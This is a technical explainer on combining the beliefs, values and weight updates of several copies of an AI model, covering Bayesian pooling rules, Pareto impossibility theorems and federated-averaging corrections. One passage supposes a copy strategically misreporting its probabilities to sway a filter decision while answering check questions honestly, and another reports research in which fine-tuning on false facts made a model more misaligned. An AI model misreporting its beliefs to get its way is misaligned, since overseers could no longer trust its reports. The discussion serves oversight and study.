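Unanimity would require a pooled probability of 0.6. Dietrich and List argue that this requirement is compelling when everyone has the same information but not when each person's information is private. As in the earlier case of the doctor and the colleague, separate evidence for the same conclusion should leave the group more confident than any of its members.

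External Bayesianity requires a pooling rule to give the same result whether the copies update on shared evidence before or after pooling. It is not a compelling requirement here, for a similar reason. If n copies each update on a private item, and all the items have the same likelihood function L, the copies' probabilities change as they would if everyone had seen one item. An externally Bayesian rule therefore applies L once, even though the group has n items, whose joint likelihood is Lⁿ if they are independent.

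Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* argues that a group should be held to evidence however few of its members have it. The paper's reasons are that evidence matters because it is true and that two people almost never learn exactly the same thing. A bookmaker who has one member's private evidence can also make a Dutch book against a group that ignores it.

### The multiplicative pool

Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with an axiom they call individualwise Bayesianity. For any copy i and any likelihood function L,

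F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ.

In other words, one copy can learn something before pooling, or the pool can learn it afterwards, with the same result. They prove that if no copy gives any world a probability of zero, the only rules that satisfy this are the multiplicative pools,

F(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω),

where P₀ is a fixed calibrating function and c makes the probabilities add up to one.

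These rules satisfy the axiom because multiplying one factor by L multiplies the whole product by L. To show that no other rule does, suppose every copy starts with a uniform distribution, and call the resulting pool P₀. Updating a uniform distribution on a likelihood equal to P₁(ω) turns it into P₁. By the axiom, replacing the first copy's uniform distribution with P₁ therefore multiplies the pool by P₁. Repeating this step for the other copies gives the full product.

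The calibrating function follows from the case in which no copy has learned anything. Every copy then still has the prior p, and the pool should be p too. So p must be proportional to P₀ × pⁿ, which makes P₀ proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. The rule for copies with a shared prior is therefore

F(ω) = c × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω) / p(ω)ⁿ⁻¹.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule directly from Bayes' theorem. If the copies' data are independent once the true world is known, the posterior given all the data is proportional to the prior p times the product of the copies' likelihoods. Each likelihood is proportional to that copy's posterior Pᵢ divided by the prior, so the combined posterior is proportional to p × (P₁/p) × … × (Pₙ/p). A server that has seen none of the data can therefore compute the same posterior as a model that saw all of it.

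For the software update, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Pooled odds | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or geometric pool | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Plain product (upco) | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Product divided by the prior | 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.5625 | 0.36 |

The plain product makes the update look safer than either copy's estimate does, even though all the new evidence counted against its safety, because it includes the prior odds of 4 twice, once through each copy. The error grows with the number of copies. If ten copies have learned nothing and all still report 0.8, the plain product gives odds of more than a million to one. The plain product is correct only when the prior is uniform.

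Dividing by the prior also solves the earlier faulty-driver problem. The copies' odds were 1.5 and 1, and the prior odds were 1/4. Multiplying the copies' odds and dividing by the prior odds gives pooled odds of 6, or a probability of 0.86, which is the same as for a single model that had read both log entries.

If every copy sees the same evidence after the split, the product would count it n times. The simplest remedy is to update the prior on that evidence too. The shared likelihood then appears n times in the numerator and n − 1 times in the denominator, so it counts once in the result.

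### Where the prior comes from

The owner of several copies has an advantage over someone pooling human opinions, because the original model is usually still available. The owner can get p by asking it the same question, in the same words and with the same context.

However, small errors in p matter because the rule divides by it n − 1 times. With ten copies, overstating the prior odds by 10% makes the pooled odds too low by a factor of about 2.4. The rule also assumes that each copy's probability is the prior correctly updated on its data, which fine-tuning does not guarantee. If every copy updates too far on its data, multiplying their odds compounds the error.

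Sometimes copies have different priors, for instance because their owner gave them different background instructions. In that case, Dietrich and List divide each copy's posterior by its prior, multiply the results together, and multiply by a prior for the group. They suggest using the geometric pool of the individual priors as the group's prior, because the individual priors rest on the same background information. Suppose copy A's evidence lowered its probability from 0.8 to 0.6, while copy B's raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The evidence multiplied A's odds by 0.375 and B's by 1.5, and the group's prior odds are 2, the geometric mean of 4 and 1. The pooled odds are 1.125, which is a probability of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that both copies reached.

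Dietrich's earlier *Bayesian group belief* (2010) concludes that members with independent information need to communicate only their priors and posteriors, not the information itself, which may be complex and hard to describe.

### When the copies' data overlap

If both copies had run exactly the same tests on the software update, the correct probability would be 0.6. Dividing the product by the prior would still give 0.36, because it would count those tests twice. If only some of the tests were the same, the correct probability could be almost anything. In each row below, both copies start at 0.8 and end at 0.6.

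| What the copies saw | Shared evidence multiplies the odds by | Each copy's private evidence multiplies them by | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 1 | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| The same tests | 0.375 | 1 | 0.60 |
| One bad result in common, separate good results | 0.1 | 3.75 | 0.85 |

No function of the prior and the two posteriors can tell these cases apart. The owner needs a record of which data each copy used. If the shared part is known, the fix is to divide by the posterior on the shared data instead of the original prior:

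F(ω) = c × P_A(ω) × P_B(ω) / P_shared(ω).

In the last row, the shared result lowers the odds from 4 to 0.4, so the pooled odds are 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.4 = 5.625, or a probability of 0.85.

The owner could save a copy of the model when the data streams split and use its answer as P_shared. If the streams cross repeatedly, it is easier to record an identifier and a likelihood for every item, then multiply in each distinct item's likelihood once. Dietrich and List point out that when only probabilities are available, evidence held by some but not all members requires a more complicated, recursive rule.

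Even a complete list of the items each copy saw would not show every dependence among them. Two log entries may come from the same miscalibrated sensor, in which case the second adds less evidence than its likelihood alone suggests. Accounting for this requires a model of how the copies' evidence is related.

**Supra-Bayesian pooling** uses such a model. An observer treats the copies' reports as evidence and updates a prior based on how probable that combination of reports would be in each possible world. Dietrich and List call this very natural from a radically Bayesian perspective but doubt that a group could find and agree on such a rich model. Dietrich adds that the result is the belief of an outside planner, not of the group. That objection matters less to an owner who just wants the best single answer. The owner could also estimate the model from test questions with known answers, by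 checking how often a claim was true when two copies gave a particular pair of probabilities. This becomes impractical with many copies because there are too many combinations of reports.

Koliander and colleagues derive the supra-Bayesian rule for estimating a single number from readings with Gaussian noise. The rule multiplies the posteriors and the prior, each raised to a power. The posteriors' powers need not add to one and can be negative. If two copies each have n readings of equal quality and share s of them, each posterior gets a power of n/(n + s). With no overlap, the power is 1 and the rule is the multiplicative pool. As s approaches n, the power falls to 1/2 and the rule becomes the geometric pool.

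When each copy has ten readings and five are shared, the power is 2/3. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 13.3 readings, although the copies have 15 distinct readings between them. Some information is lost because each copy reports only a summary of its ten readings, which does not separate the shared five from the rest. A third copy that had seen only the shared five would solve this. Its posterior would be P_shared, which the owner could divide out by giving it a power of −1.

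**Covariance intersection** combines estimates when nobody knows how they are correlated, and is designed to avoid understating the uncertainty of the result. Engineers use it to combine position estimates from several sensors tracking the same target. Koliander and colleagues explain that, for Gaussian distributions, it is a geometric pool, with weights usually chosen to make the pooled uncertainty as small as possible.

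For example, copy A estimates two quantities with variances of 1 and 9, and copy B estimates the same quantities with variances of 9 and 1. Covariance intersection averages the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), which gives a variance of 1.8 for each quantity. The two variances then add up to 3.6, compared with 10 for either copy alone. If the errors were known to be independent, and the prior contained almost no information, the precisions could be added instead, and each variance would be 0.9.

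Geometric pooling avoids double counting because its weights add up to one. Evidence that every copy saw counts exactly once, but evidence that only one copy saw counts in proportion to that copy's weight, which is too little. For the software update, a geometric pool gives a probability of 0.6 when separate tests support only 0.36, so it makes installing the update look safer than the tests justify.

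### Pooling more than once

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, measure how much private evidence a geometric pool loses. Two people with the same prior want to know how likely a coin is to land heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin, the result is the same as if they had updated on 50 heads in 100 tosses. That proportion is right, but they saw 200 tosses between them, so the pool is more uncertain than it should be. A linear pool does worse, with one peak near 0.3 and another near 0.7.

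They generalise this by raising the product of the two distributions to a power α, so that the pool uses a fraction α of the combined data. Setting α to 1 uses all of it, but counts some data twice when the same people pool again. Suppose one person tosses heads and the other tails, they pool, and then both toss tails and pool again. Each person's distribution already includes the first two tosses, so the second pool gives the result for six tosses with two heads, when there were only four tosses with one head. With α at 1/2, the proportion stays right however often they pool, but the effective sample is too small.

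Pettigrew and Weisberg present this as a trade-off, but copies of a model can avoid it if their owner saves the pooled distribution after each round. That distribution is the shared prior for the next round, so dividing by it removes the repeated tosses. Dividing by the original prior each time would count earlier tosses more than once.

A group can also recover the lost evidence if each member exaggerates its own data before pooling. A geometric pool of 50 agents reduces the weight of each agent's data to a fiftieth, so Pettigrew and Weisberg propose that each agent update as if it had seen its own data 50 times. In simulations by Igor Douven, groups that pooled geometrically became more accurate when their members gave extra credit to whichever hypothesis best fitted their data. Pettigrew and Weisberg's explanation is that the extra credit partly made up for the evidence lost in pooling.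 Copies of a model can safely exaggerate their data this way only if all of them take part in the pool and their data don't overlap.

### Bayes-compatibility

A pooling rule is Bayes-compatible if it always gives the same answer as supra-Bayesian pooling. When the members share a prior, a linear pool with positive weights is Bayes-compatible only if all members are certain to report the same probability. Baccelli and Stewart attribute this impossibility result to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995).

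The reason is that averaging reduces the variation that learning produces. Before any data arrive, the expected value of each copy's eventual probability is the prior. The probability based on all the reports must vary around the prior at least as much as any one copy's does, since it uses at least as much information. A weighted average of the copies' probabilities can vary that much only if they all vary by the same amount and always move together. Since they also have the same expected value, they would then have to be identical.

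Geometric pools do better in a special case. Baccelli and Stewart assume that the copies share a prior that gives every world a positive probability, that each copy learns a true fact that rules out some worlds, and that each reports its whole distribution over worlds. They prove that the geometric pool then equals the prior conditioned on all the facts together. The pool is zero in any world that some copy has ruled out. In the remaining worlds, each copy's distribution is the prior multiplied by a constant, and so is the geometric mean of those distributions.

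The earlier three-server example is a case of this. The weights make no difference, as long as none is zero and they add up to one. Overlap makes no difference either, because ruling out a world twice has the same effect as ruling it out once.

Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections to using this result to argue for geometric pooling. First, other rules have the same property, including harmonic pooling, which multiplies two probabilities, divides by their sum and rescales. Second, if the members have different priors, the geometric pool mixes those too, even for a member who wants only the other's evidence. Third, a member who reports a full distribution over worlds has already revealed which worlds they ruled out, so it would be easier to report the fact they learned.

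The last objection is especially strong for copies of a model. A copy that can list every world it has ruled out can usually send the log entry that ruled them out, and the original model can update on that entry. Pooling is most useful when the evidence is graded, bulky or confidential. This theorem does not apply in those cases, and the multiplicative pool is the better rule if the data are separate and the prior is known.

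### Applying the rule to a model's weights

The same rule can combine what copies have learned about the best values for a model's weights, θ. But the exact posterior over θ is too complicated to calculate, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the Gaussian distributions. *Partitioned Variational Inference* (Ashman, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this when each copy's data must stay with that copy.

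The server keeps an approximate posterior, q, which is the prior multiplied by one factor for each copy. Ashman and colleagues call copy k's factor, tₖ, an approximate likelihood. It approximates the effect that the copy's data have on the posterior. At the start, every factor is 1 and q equals the prior. Each round has these steps:

1. The server sends the current q to one or more copies.
2. Each of these copies divides q by its own factor. The result, known as the cavity distribution, contains the prior and what the other copies have contributed, but nothing from this copy's data.
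3. The copy multiplies the cavity distribution by the exact likelihood of its data and finds the member of the simple family, qₖ, that is closest to the product in KL divergence.
4. The copy refines its factor by multiplying the old one by qₖ/q, and sends the server the change.
5. The server multiplies q by all the changes it has received.

The rounds continue until the factors stop changing. Multiplying Gaussian distributions adds their precisions and precision-weighted means, and dividing them subtracts these quantities. The same arithmetic can also merge network weights.

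In the software update example, the cavity step keeps each copy from counting its own tests twice. In the first round, both copies receive odds of 4 and return 1.5, so each copy's factor is 0.375. The server multiplies the starting odds by both factors to get 0.5625, or a probability of 0.36. In the second round, copy A receives 0.5625, divides by its own factor to get 1.5, then applies its tests again and gets 0.5625. Nothing changes, so the procedure stops. If copy A had skipped the division, it would have returned a probability of 0.17.

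This example needs only one round because its factors are exact. For a neural network the factors are approximations, and the best approximation for one copy's data depends on which values of θ fit the other copies' data, so the copies refine their factors over more rounds.

When all M copies report at once, the server's new distribution is proportional to the product of their results divided by the old q raised to the power M − 1. This is the multiplicative pool again, with q, the last pooled distribution, as the shared prior. Ashman and colleagues prove that if the procedure converges, it reaches an optimum of variational inference on all the data together, however the data were divided.

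The approximations can make q oscillate or diverge instead of settling. The division can also produce something that isn't a probability distribution. If q has a precision of 10 and two copies return precisions of 4 and 5, the new precision is 4 + 5 − 10 = −1, which is invalid because precision must be positive. Ashman and colleagues prevent this by damping, which means applying only a fraction of each change. They found that training was stable when the fraction was proportional to 1/M.

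If the part is exactly 1/M, the server's step becomes an equally weighted geometric pool. Later rounds recover the evidence this leaves out, because each copy removes only its damped factor before applying its data again. For the software update, the pooled probability is 0.60 after the first round, 0.48 after the second and 0.42 after the third, and it continues towards 0.36. The method has the stability of the geometric pool and eventually reaches the answer of the multiplicative one, but it requires more communication.

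The copies can also report one at a time, which takes fewer messages and often needs no damping. But Ashman and colleagues found that this can fail to converge when many copies have very different data, because q is biased towards whichever copy reported last. They found simultaneous reports particularly effective for such data. A third option is to let each copy report whenever it finishes. This suits unreliable connections, but a copy may then return a factor calculated from an outdated q.

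## When copies differ in values as well as beliefs

The pooling rules described so far assume that the copies have the same objectives. Acme's board members disagreed about the two factories, but they all wanted to maximise profit. Copies that have worked for different users or been trained on different tasks may also have different behavioural objectives, in which case their owner has to combine values as well as probabilities. This is harder than combining either alone, because two copies can recommend the same act while disagreeing about both the facts and the goal.

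### Utility and the Pareto condition

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard theory of rational choice recommends the act with the highest expected utility. If a copy's choices are consistent enough, we can describe them as if the copy stored a table of utilities, although language models do not store one.

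The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one act to another whenever every member does, and a companion condition requires it to be indifferent whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone agrees on the probabilities, and the group and its members all maximise expected utility, the companion condition makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' functions. Someone still has to choose a common scale, because multiplying one copy's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices but gives it ten times the influence on the sum. One option is to rescale each copy's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

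Harsanyi's theorem covers copies that disagree only about values, and linear pooling respects the unanimous preferences of copies that disagree only about facts. Neither is enough when copies disagree about both. Suppose two copies advise on whether to replace a content filter. Copy 1 has worked for a research lab and favours permissive filters, while copy 2 has worked for a school and favours strict ones. E is the event that the new filter is more permissive than the old one, and both copies assign a utility of 0 to keeping the old filter.

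| | Probability of E | Utility if E | Utility if not E | Expected utility of replacing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Copy 2 | 0.1 | −5 | 1 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both copies recommend the new filter, but averaging their probabilities and their utilities gives it an expected utility of −2, so the group rejects it. Geometric pooling also gives E a probability of 0.5, so switching to it would not change the result.

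The utilities come from a story in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) about two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. Copy 1 accepts the new filter only if it gives E a probability above 5/6, and copy 2 only if it gives E a probability below 1/6. If the copies shared their evidence and came to agree on the probability of E, at least one would change its recommendation.

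### Why no compromise satisfies the Pareto condition

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine beliefs and values separately, so that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities and its utilities only on their utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all members share, and that its choices always satisfy the Pareto condition. They proved that a group can meet these requirements only by taking its probabilities from a single member.

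In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993; final version 1995), Mongin reached a similar result without assuming separate aggregation. The theorems require the group and its members to satisfy Savage's axioms, which imply that each maximises expected utility using its own probabilities. They also require the members to be diverse enough. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* proves the two-member case in a closely related framework. If the two members' probabilities differ, and neither one's utilities are a rescaled or reversed version of the other's, the Pareto condition forces the group to adopt both the probabilities and the utilities of one member.

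A stronger Pareto condition also requires the group to prefer an act when one member prefers it and the others are indifferent. Even a dictatorship fails this condition, because when the dictator is indifferent, so is the group, even if another member has a preference. No rule then satisfies all the conditions.

The filter example shows where the conflict comes from. The Pareto condition makes the group's expected utility for every act a weighted sum of the copies' expected utilities. With equal weights, the sum multiplies copy 1's utilities by 0.9 and copy 2's by 0.1 for outcomes that occur if E is true, and by 0.1 and 0.9 for outcomes that occur if E is false. The group would therefore have to give copy 1's values nine times as much weight as copy 2's if the filter is permissive, and one ninth as much if it is strict. No single utility function can do both. Other positive weights don't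 help, because the ratio of copy 1's weight to copy 2's would still be 81 times as large if E is true as if E is false.

The group could satisfy the Pareto condition if its values could depend on the actual state of the world. But Mongin points out that its choices would then no longer determine its probabilities. For example, copy 1 would make the same choices if it gave E a probability of 0.5 but valued every outcome 1.8 times as much when E is true and 0.2 times as much when E is false. When Mongin adds assumptions that fix the probabilities, the dictatorship results hold again for any set of states in which the members' values are diverse enough.

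### Spurious unanimity

Most people who have written about these theorems would give up the Pareto condition before giving up expected utility. Mongin (2015) argues directly for this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. Unanimity is spurious when people prefer the same act for conflicting reasons. Mongin argues that a preference does not by itself give an observer a reason to act, so the observer has to rely on the reasons behind it. If those reasons conflict, the agreement gives the observer no additional reason to act.

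Spurious agreement is common in theory. Under Savage's axioms, if two members have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order, they agree spuriously on infinitely many acts. Copies with different values could therefore agree spuriously even after their beliefs have become quite similar.

One of the two main replies from defenders of the Pareto condition comes from Billot and Vergopoulos (2014), who object that weakening it leads to puzzling situations in which society may contradict a unanimous view. This objection has some force if the copies represent people who must live with the decision, but less if the owner only wants a good decision, since the copies in the filter example cannot both be right about the filter.

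The other reply is that the spurious unanimity objection relies on a distinction between beliefs and values that nobody can observe. As the two descriptions of copy 1 show, choices alone do not reveal whether an agent has unusual beliefs or unusual values. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) cites Sprumont (2018) for this behaviourist position, which keeps the full Pareto condition and rejects the notion of belief that the objection needs. The reply is weaker for agents that can also report their probabilities, as language models can, although an owner then has to trust the reports.

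Critics of the Pareto condition also disagree about how far the objection extends. Mongin applies it even when the facts are certain. In one example, a bridge will make life easier for the poor and end a traditional way of life. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin thinks their shared support should not settle the matter. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* for a narrower view, that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. Their version of the condition requires following a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The bridge passes this test, but the new filter fails because no probability is both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

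### Limiting the Pareto condition to agreed probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the indifference version of the condition only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities that all members agree on. The members disagree about the probabilities of the outcomes of replacing the filter, so the group may refuse to replace it. They prove that the group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. Guaranteeing positive weights requires further conditions.

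A condition about agreed probabilities determines how to combine disputed ones. Suppose every member gives an event a probability of 1/2. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

Suppose that every member gives events A and B the same probability, but the group does not. Because Savage's framework allows events to be divided as finely as necessary, we could combine parts of A and of B's complement into an event that every member gives probability 1/2 and the group does not. This is impossible, so the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. This property, called eventwise independence, leads to linear pooling.

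The drawback is that linear pooling does not commute with conditionalization. In Dietrich's version of the duel, a group that averages both beliefs and utilities initially gives the duel an expected utility of −0.75. Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. Conditioning the group's earlier probabilities on this information raises the duel's expected utility to about 0.08, so the group should now approve it. But averaging the men's updated probabilities gives an expected utility of −0.19, so the group still refuses.

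Dietrich avoids this by restricting the Pareto condition further, to cases where the copies agree on the probability of every event. When there are at least three states, the only continuous rules that satisfy this condition and update correctly on shared information combine utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. The weights may depend on the copies' values but not on their beliefs.

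The narrower condition also deals with a problem that the restricted one leaves open: people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity* gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball and put it back. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each then gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because it is true only if the other ball was also white. Anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the claim is certainly true.

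A linear pool of their opinions still gives the claim a probability of 0.1. Pooling geometrically over the four possible pairs of draws gives it a probability of 1, because each person has ruled out every pair in which their own ball was black. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato.

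### Fixing the values and pooling the beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante argue that choosing the group's beliefs is a problem about knowledge and choosing its values is a problem about ethics, so we should not require one theorem to solve both. One of their Pareto conditions covers only acts that depend on events to which people with very different beliefs give almost the same probability, such as whether a distant decimal digit of a measurement is even. This condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities but does not determine the group's probabilities, so the owner can choose a pooling rule that suits the copies' evidence.

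An owner of copies can go further and specify the utilities the system should use, instead of combining the copies' values. The owner then asks the copies for the probabilities of outcomes rather than recommendations, pools those probabilities and calculates the expected utility of each act. If the school in the filter example owned both copies, it would use utilities of −5 and 1 and install the new filter only if the pooled probability of E was below 1/6. At a pooled probability of 0.5, it would keep the old filter or run more tests, even though both copies recommended the change.

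This works only if the copies report their probabilities honestly. Copy 1 still favours installing the new filter, and under the school's rule it could get the filter installed by reporting that the filter is probably strict, though it believes the opposite. Checking the copies on questions with known answers helps, but a copy might answer those honestly and misreport only when it has a stake in the decision.

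### Whether a network's weights keep beliefs and values apart

Combining copies' updates or weights without changing their values requires what they have learned to be stored separately from those values. A route planner, for example, might predict travel times with one component and read the driver's preference for avoiding tolls from a setting. Its owner could pool what several copies had learned about traffic without changing the setting. Language models are not designed with this division, because training can adjust the same weights whether an example contains a fact or rewards a behaviour. Some separation could still develop during training, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

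Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, provide evidence that factual training can change a model's values. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and measured how often its answers were misaligned (roughly, expressed harmful or deceptive aims). When the training answers were about mathematics, the rate rose from 4% for mildly wrong answers to over 60% for the most wrong ones, with little loss of general ability.

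A second experiment changed one fact at a time, which is closer to what a deployed copy might learn. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already tended to believe, all about recent events, and trained it on a false version of each. They then estimated what it believed using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

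The same experiment also gives some evidence that beliefs can change without values changing as much. When the training data described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model believed it more deeply, and for 11 of the 12 facts was less misaligned, than when the data came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood. One explanation is that the second kind of data caused more misalignment because it failed to change the belief and instead trained the model to say what it did not believe, which taught it dishonesty.

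Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that changes in values can be recognised inside the network. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of harmful data changed along nearly the same internal direction, and Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that both predicts and controls the misbehaviour. If a change in values always took this form, an owner might be able to remove it and keep the new knowledge. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured their two kinds of false data along similar directions for traits such as dishonesty and got about the same results for both, even though one kind caused more misalignment. Ordinary content filters also flagged almost none of the data of either kind.

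None of this establishes whether beliefs and values depend on different weights. To test that directly, researchers would have to change some weights to alter a belief without affecting behaviour elsewhere, then change other weights to alter that behaviour without affecting the belief. The single-fact experiment compared false facts with true ones that the model already tended to believe, whereas copies in deployment will often learn facts that are true but surprising. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues expect these to carry the same risk, because a model cannot tell a surprising truth from a falsehood, but the experiment did not test this. Later experiments on how traits pass between models also give reason to doubt that harmless data leaves values unchanged.

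Until there is better evidence, an owner should treat every update to the weights as a possible change in values, even if the training data contained only facts. The owner should test each copy's behaviour on unrelated questions before adding its update to the combined model. If a new fact contradicts what the model believes, the training data should explain how the fact came about and what follows from it, instead of just having the model repeat the fact. Keeping facts in notes outside the weights, where possible, avoids this particular risk.

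## Averaging gradients and local updates

Copies that are still training can share what they learn by averaging their gradients or their local updates. Averaging local updates requires far fewer exchanges, but it can lead to the minimum of a different loss from the intended one. Several methods correct for this, but each requires more communication, slows training or reduces accuracy.

### One gradient from each copy

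Let Fᵢ(w) be copy i's average loss on its own data at weights w, and let pᵢ be the share that its data should have in training, with the shares adding up to one. The training objective is

F(w) = p₁F₁(w) + … + pₙFₙ(w).

The gradient of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the gradients, so

∇F(w) = p₁∇F₁(w) + … + pₙ∇Fₙ(w).

This holds no matter how different the copies' data are, as long as every copy computes its gradient at the same w and the server uses the intended shares. If each copy uses a random batch of its data, the average is noisy but unbiased. Standard data-parallel training, in which all the chips in a data centre exchange gradients after every step, works this way.

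If the shares depend on the amount of data, a language model's data is usually measured in tokens. If one copy's batch has 1,000 tokens and another's has 3,000, a plain average of their mean gradients gives each token in the smaller batch three times the weight of each token in the larger one.

### Several steps before each average

Federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, exchanges updates less often. Each round goes as follows:

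1. The server sends its current weights to the copies, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each copy trains for several steps on its own data.
3. Each copy sends back its local update.
4. The server averages the local updates using the shares pᵢ and adds the result to its weights.

If every copy takes one step of plain gradient descent, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their gradients. From the second step on, the copies compute their gradients at different weights, and client drift begins.

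Drift can bias the result even when all copies take the same number of steps. Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, give the example of two copies with losses (w − 3)²/2 and (w − 50)². If both copies are weighted equally, the combined loss is lowest at w = 34.3. At a step size of 0.1, FedAvg settles at about 33.8 if each copy takes two steps per round, and at about 26.6 if each takes 50. After 50 steps, each copy has almost reached its own minimum, so the server averages about 3 and 50. The second loss rises twice as steeply from its minimum and should count for more, but averaging the minima ignores this difference.

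### Unequal numbers of steps

The bias is usually larger when some copies take more steps than others. Suppose copy A has the loss (w + 1)²/2 and copy B has the loss (w − 1)²/2, with equal shares, so the combined loss is lowest at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves a copy a tenth of the remaining distance to its own minimum. If A takes one step per round and B takes ten, A covers 10% of its distance to −1, and B covers 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of its distance to 1. The average stops moving where the two changes cancel, at about w = 0.73.

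A smaller step size makes this slightly worse, because B's total change gets closer to ten times that of a single step. The average then settles closer to (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.82. More generally, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that if copy i takes τᵢ small steps per round, FedAvg minimises a loss in which that copy's share is proportional to pᵢτᵢ instead of pᵢ. They call this objective inconsistency.

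In the original version of FedAvg, copies normally take different numbers of steps, because each makes a fixed number of passes over its own data. In an earlier example, copy A had 300 examples and the loss (w − 1)², and copy B had 100 examples and the loss (w − 5)². With batches of ten, one pass takes A 30 steps and B 10. Their effective shares are then proportional to 0.75 × 30 and 0.25 × 10, or 0.9 and 0.1. This counts the amount of data twice, once in the averaging weights and once in the step counts, and moves the minimum from w = 2 to w = 1.4.

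### Corrections and their costs

**FedNova**, which Wang and colleagues proposed, divides each local update by the number of steps that produced it before averaging. The server then multiplies the average by a typical number of steps so that training doesn't slow down. In the example with one step against ten, this changes the result from 0.73 to about −0.21.

The remaining error has the opposite sign because B's steps get shorter as B approaches its own minimum. Its ten steps cover 65% of the distance, an average of 6.5% per step, compared with 10% for A's single step. Dividing by ten therefore gives B too little weight. This error comes from drift and disappears as the step size shrinks.

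| Step size | FedAvg settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

FedNova needs no extra communication, since each copy sends its usual update, rescaled. But very small steps make training slow. Mitra and colleagues point out that both FedNova and FedProx converge either quickly to a slightly wrong point or slowly to the right one.

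**FedProx** pulls each copy toward the weights it received, w₀, by adding a penalty of (μ/2)(w − w₀)² to its loss. In the example, a μ of 1 moves the result from 0.73 to 0.63, and a μ of 4 moves it to 0.33. At a μ of 9 the result is 0, but only because B reaches the minimum of its penalized loss in one step and its other nine steps do nothing. Wang and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a larger μ reduces the inconsistency without eliminating it and slows convergence.

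**SCAFFOLD** corrects every local step using control variates, which are records of recent gradients. Copy i keeps a record cᵢ of its own average gradient in the last round, and the server keeps the average of these records, c. Each local step is then

w ← w − η(∇Fᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c),

where η is the step size. At w = 0 in the example, A's gradient is 1 and B's is −1. Once the records have settled at these values, c is 0 and the corrected gradient of each copy is also 0. Both copies then stay at the correct minimum however many steps they take.

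The records double the traffic. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, count two model-sized vectors sent to each copy per round and two sent back, compared with one each way for FedAvg. The records also go out of date, especially for copies that rarely take part, and Mitra and colleagues note that outdated records can push the copies away from a minimum they have already reached. SCAFFOLD's design assumes that every copy takes the same number of steps. VRLSGD, a related method, diverged when Wang and colleagues tested it with step counts that varied at random.

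**FedLin**, from Mitra and colleagues, replaces the old records with gradients that all the copies compute at the shared weights in every round. It also gives copies that take more steps a smaller step size. For smooth, strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), they prove that it converges quickly to the right point. However, the progress they can guarantee per round is no better with many local steps than with one, and they show that for some simple losses the extra steps don't speed up convergence at all.

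| Method | Where the example settles at step size 0.1 | Vectors sent to and from each copy per round | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.73 | 1 and 1 | Unequal steps change the objective |
| FedProx, μ = 1 | 0.63 | 1 and 1 | Less bias, but slower |
| FedNova | −0.21 | 1 and 1 | Drift, unless steps are small |
| SCAFFOLD | 0 | 2 and 2 | Outdated records |
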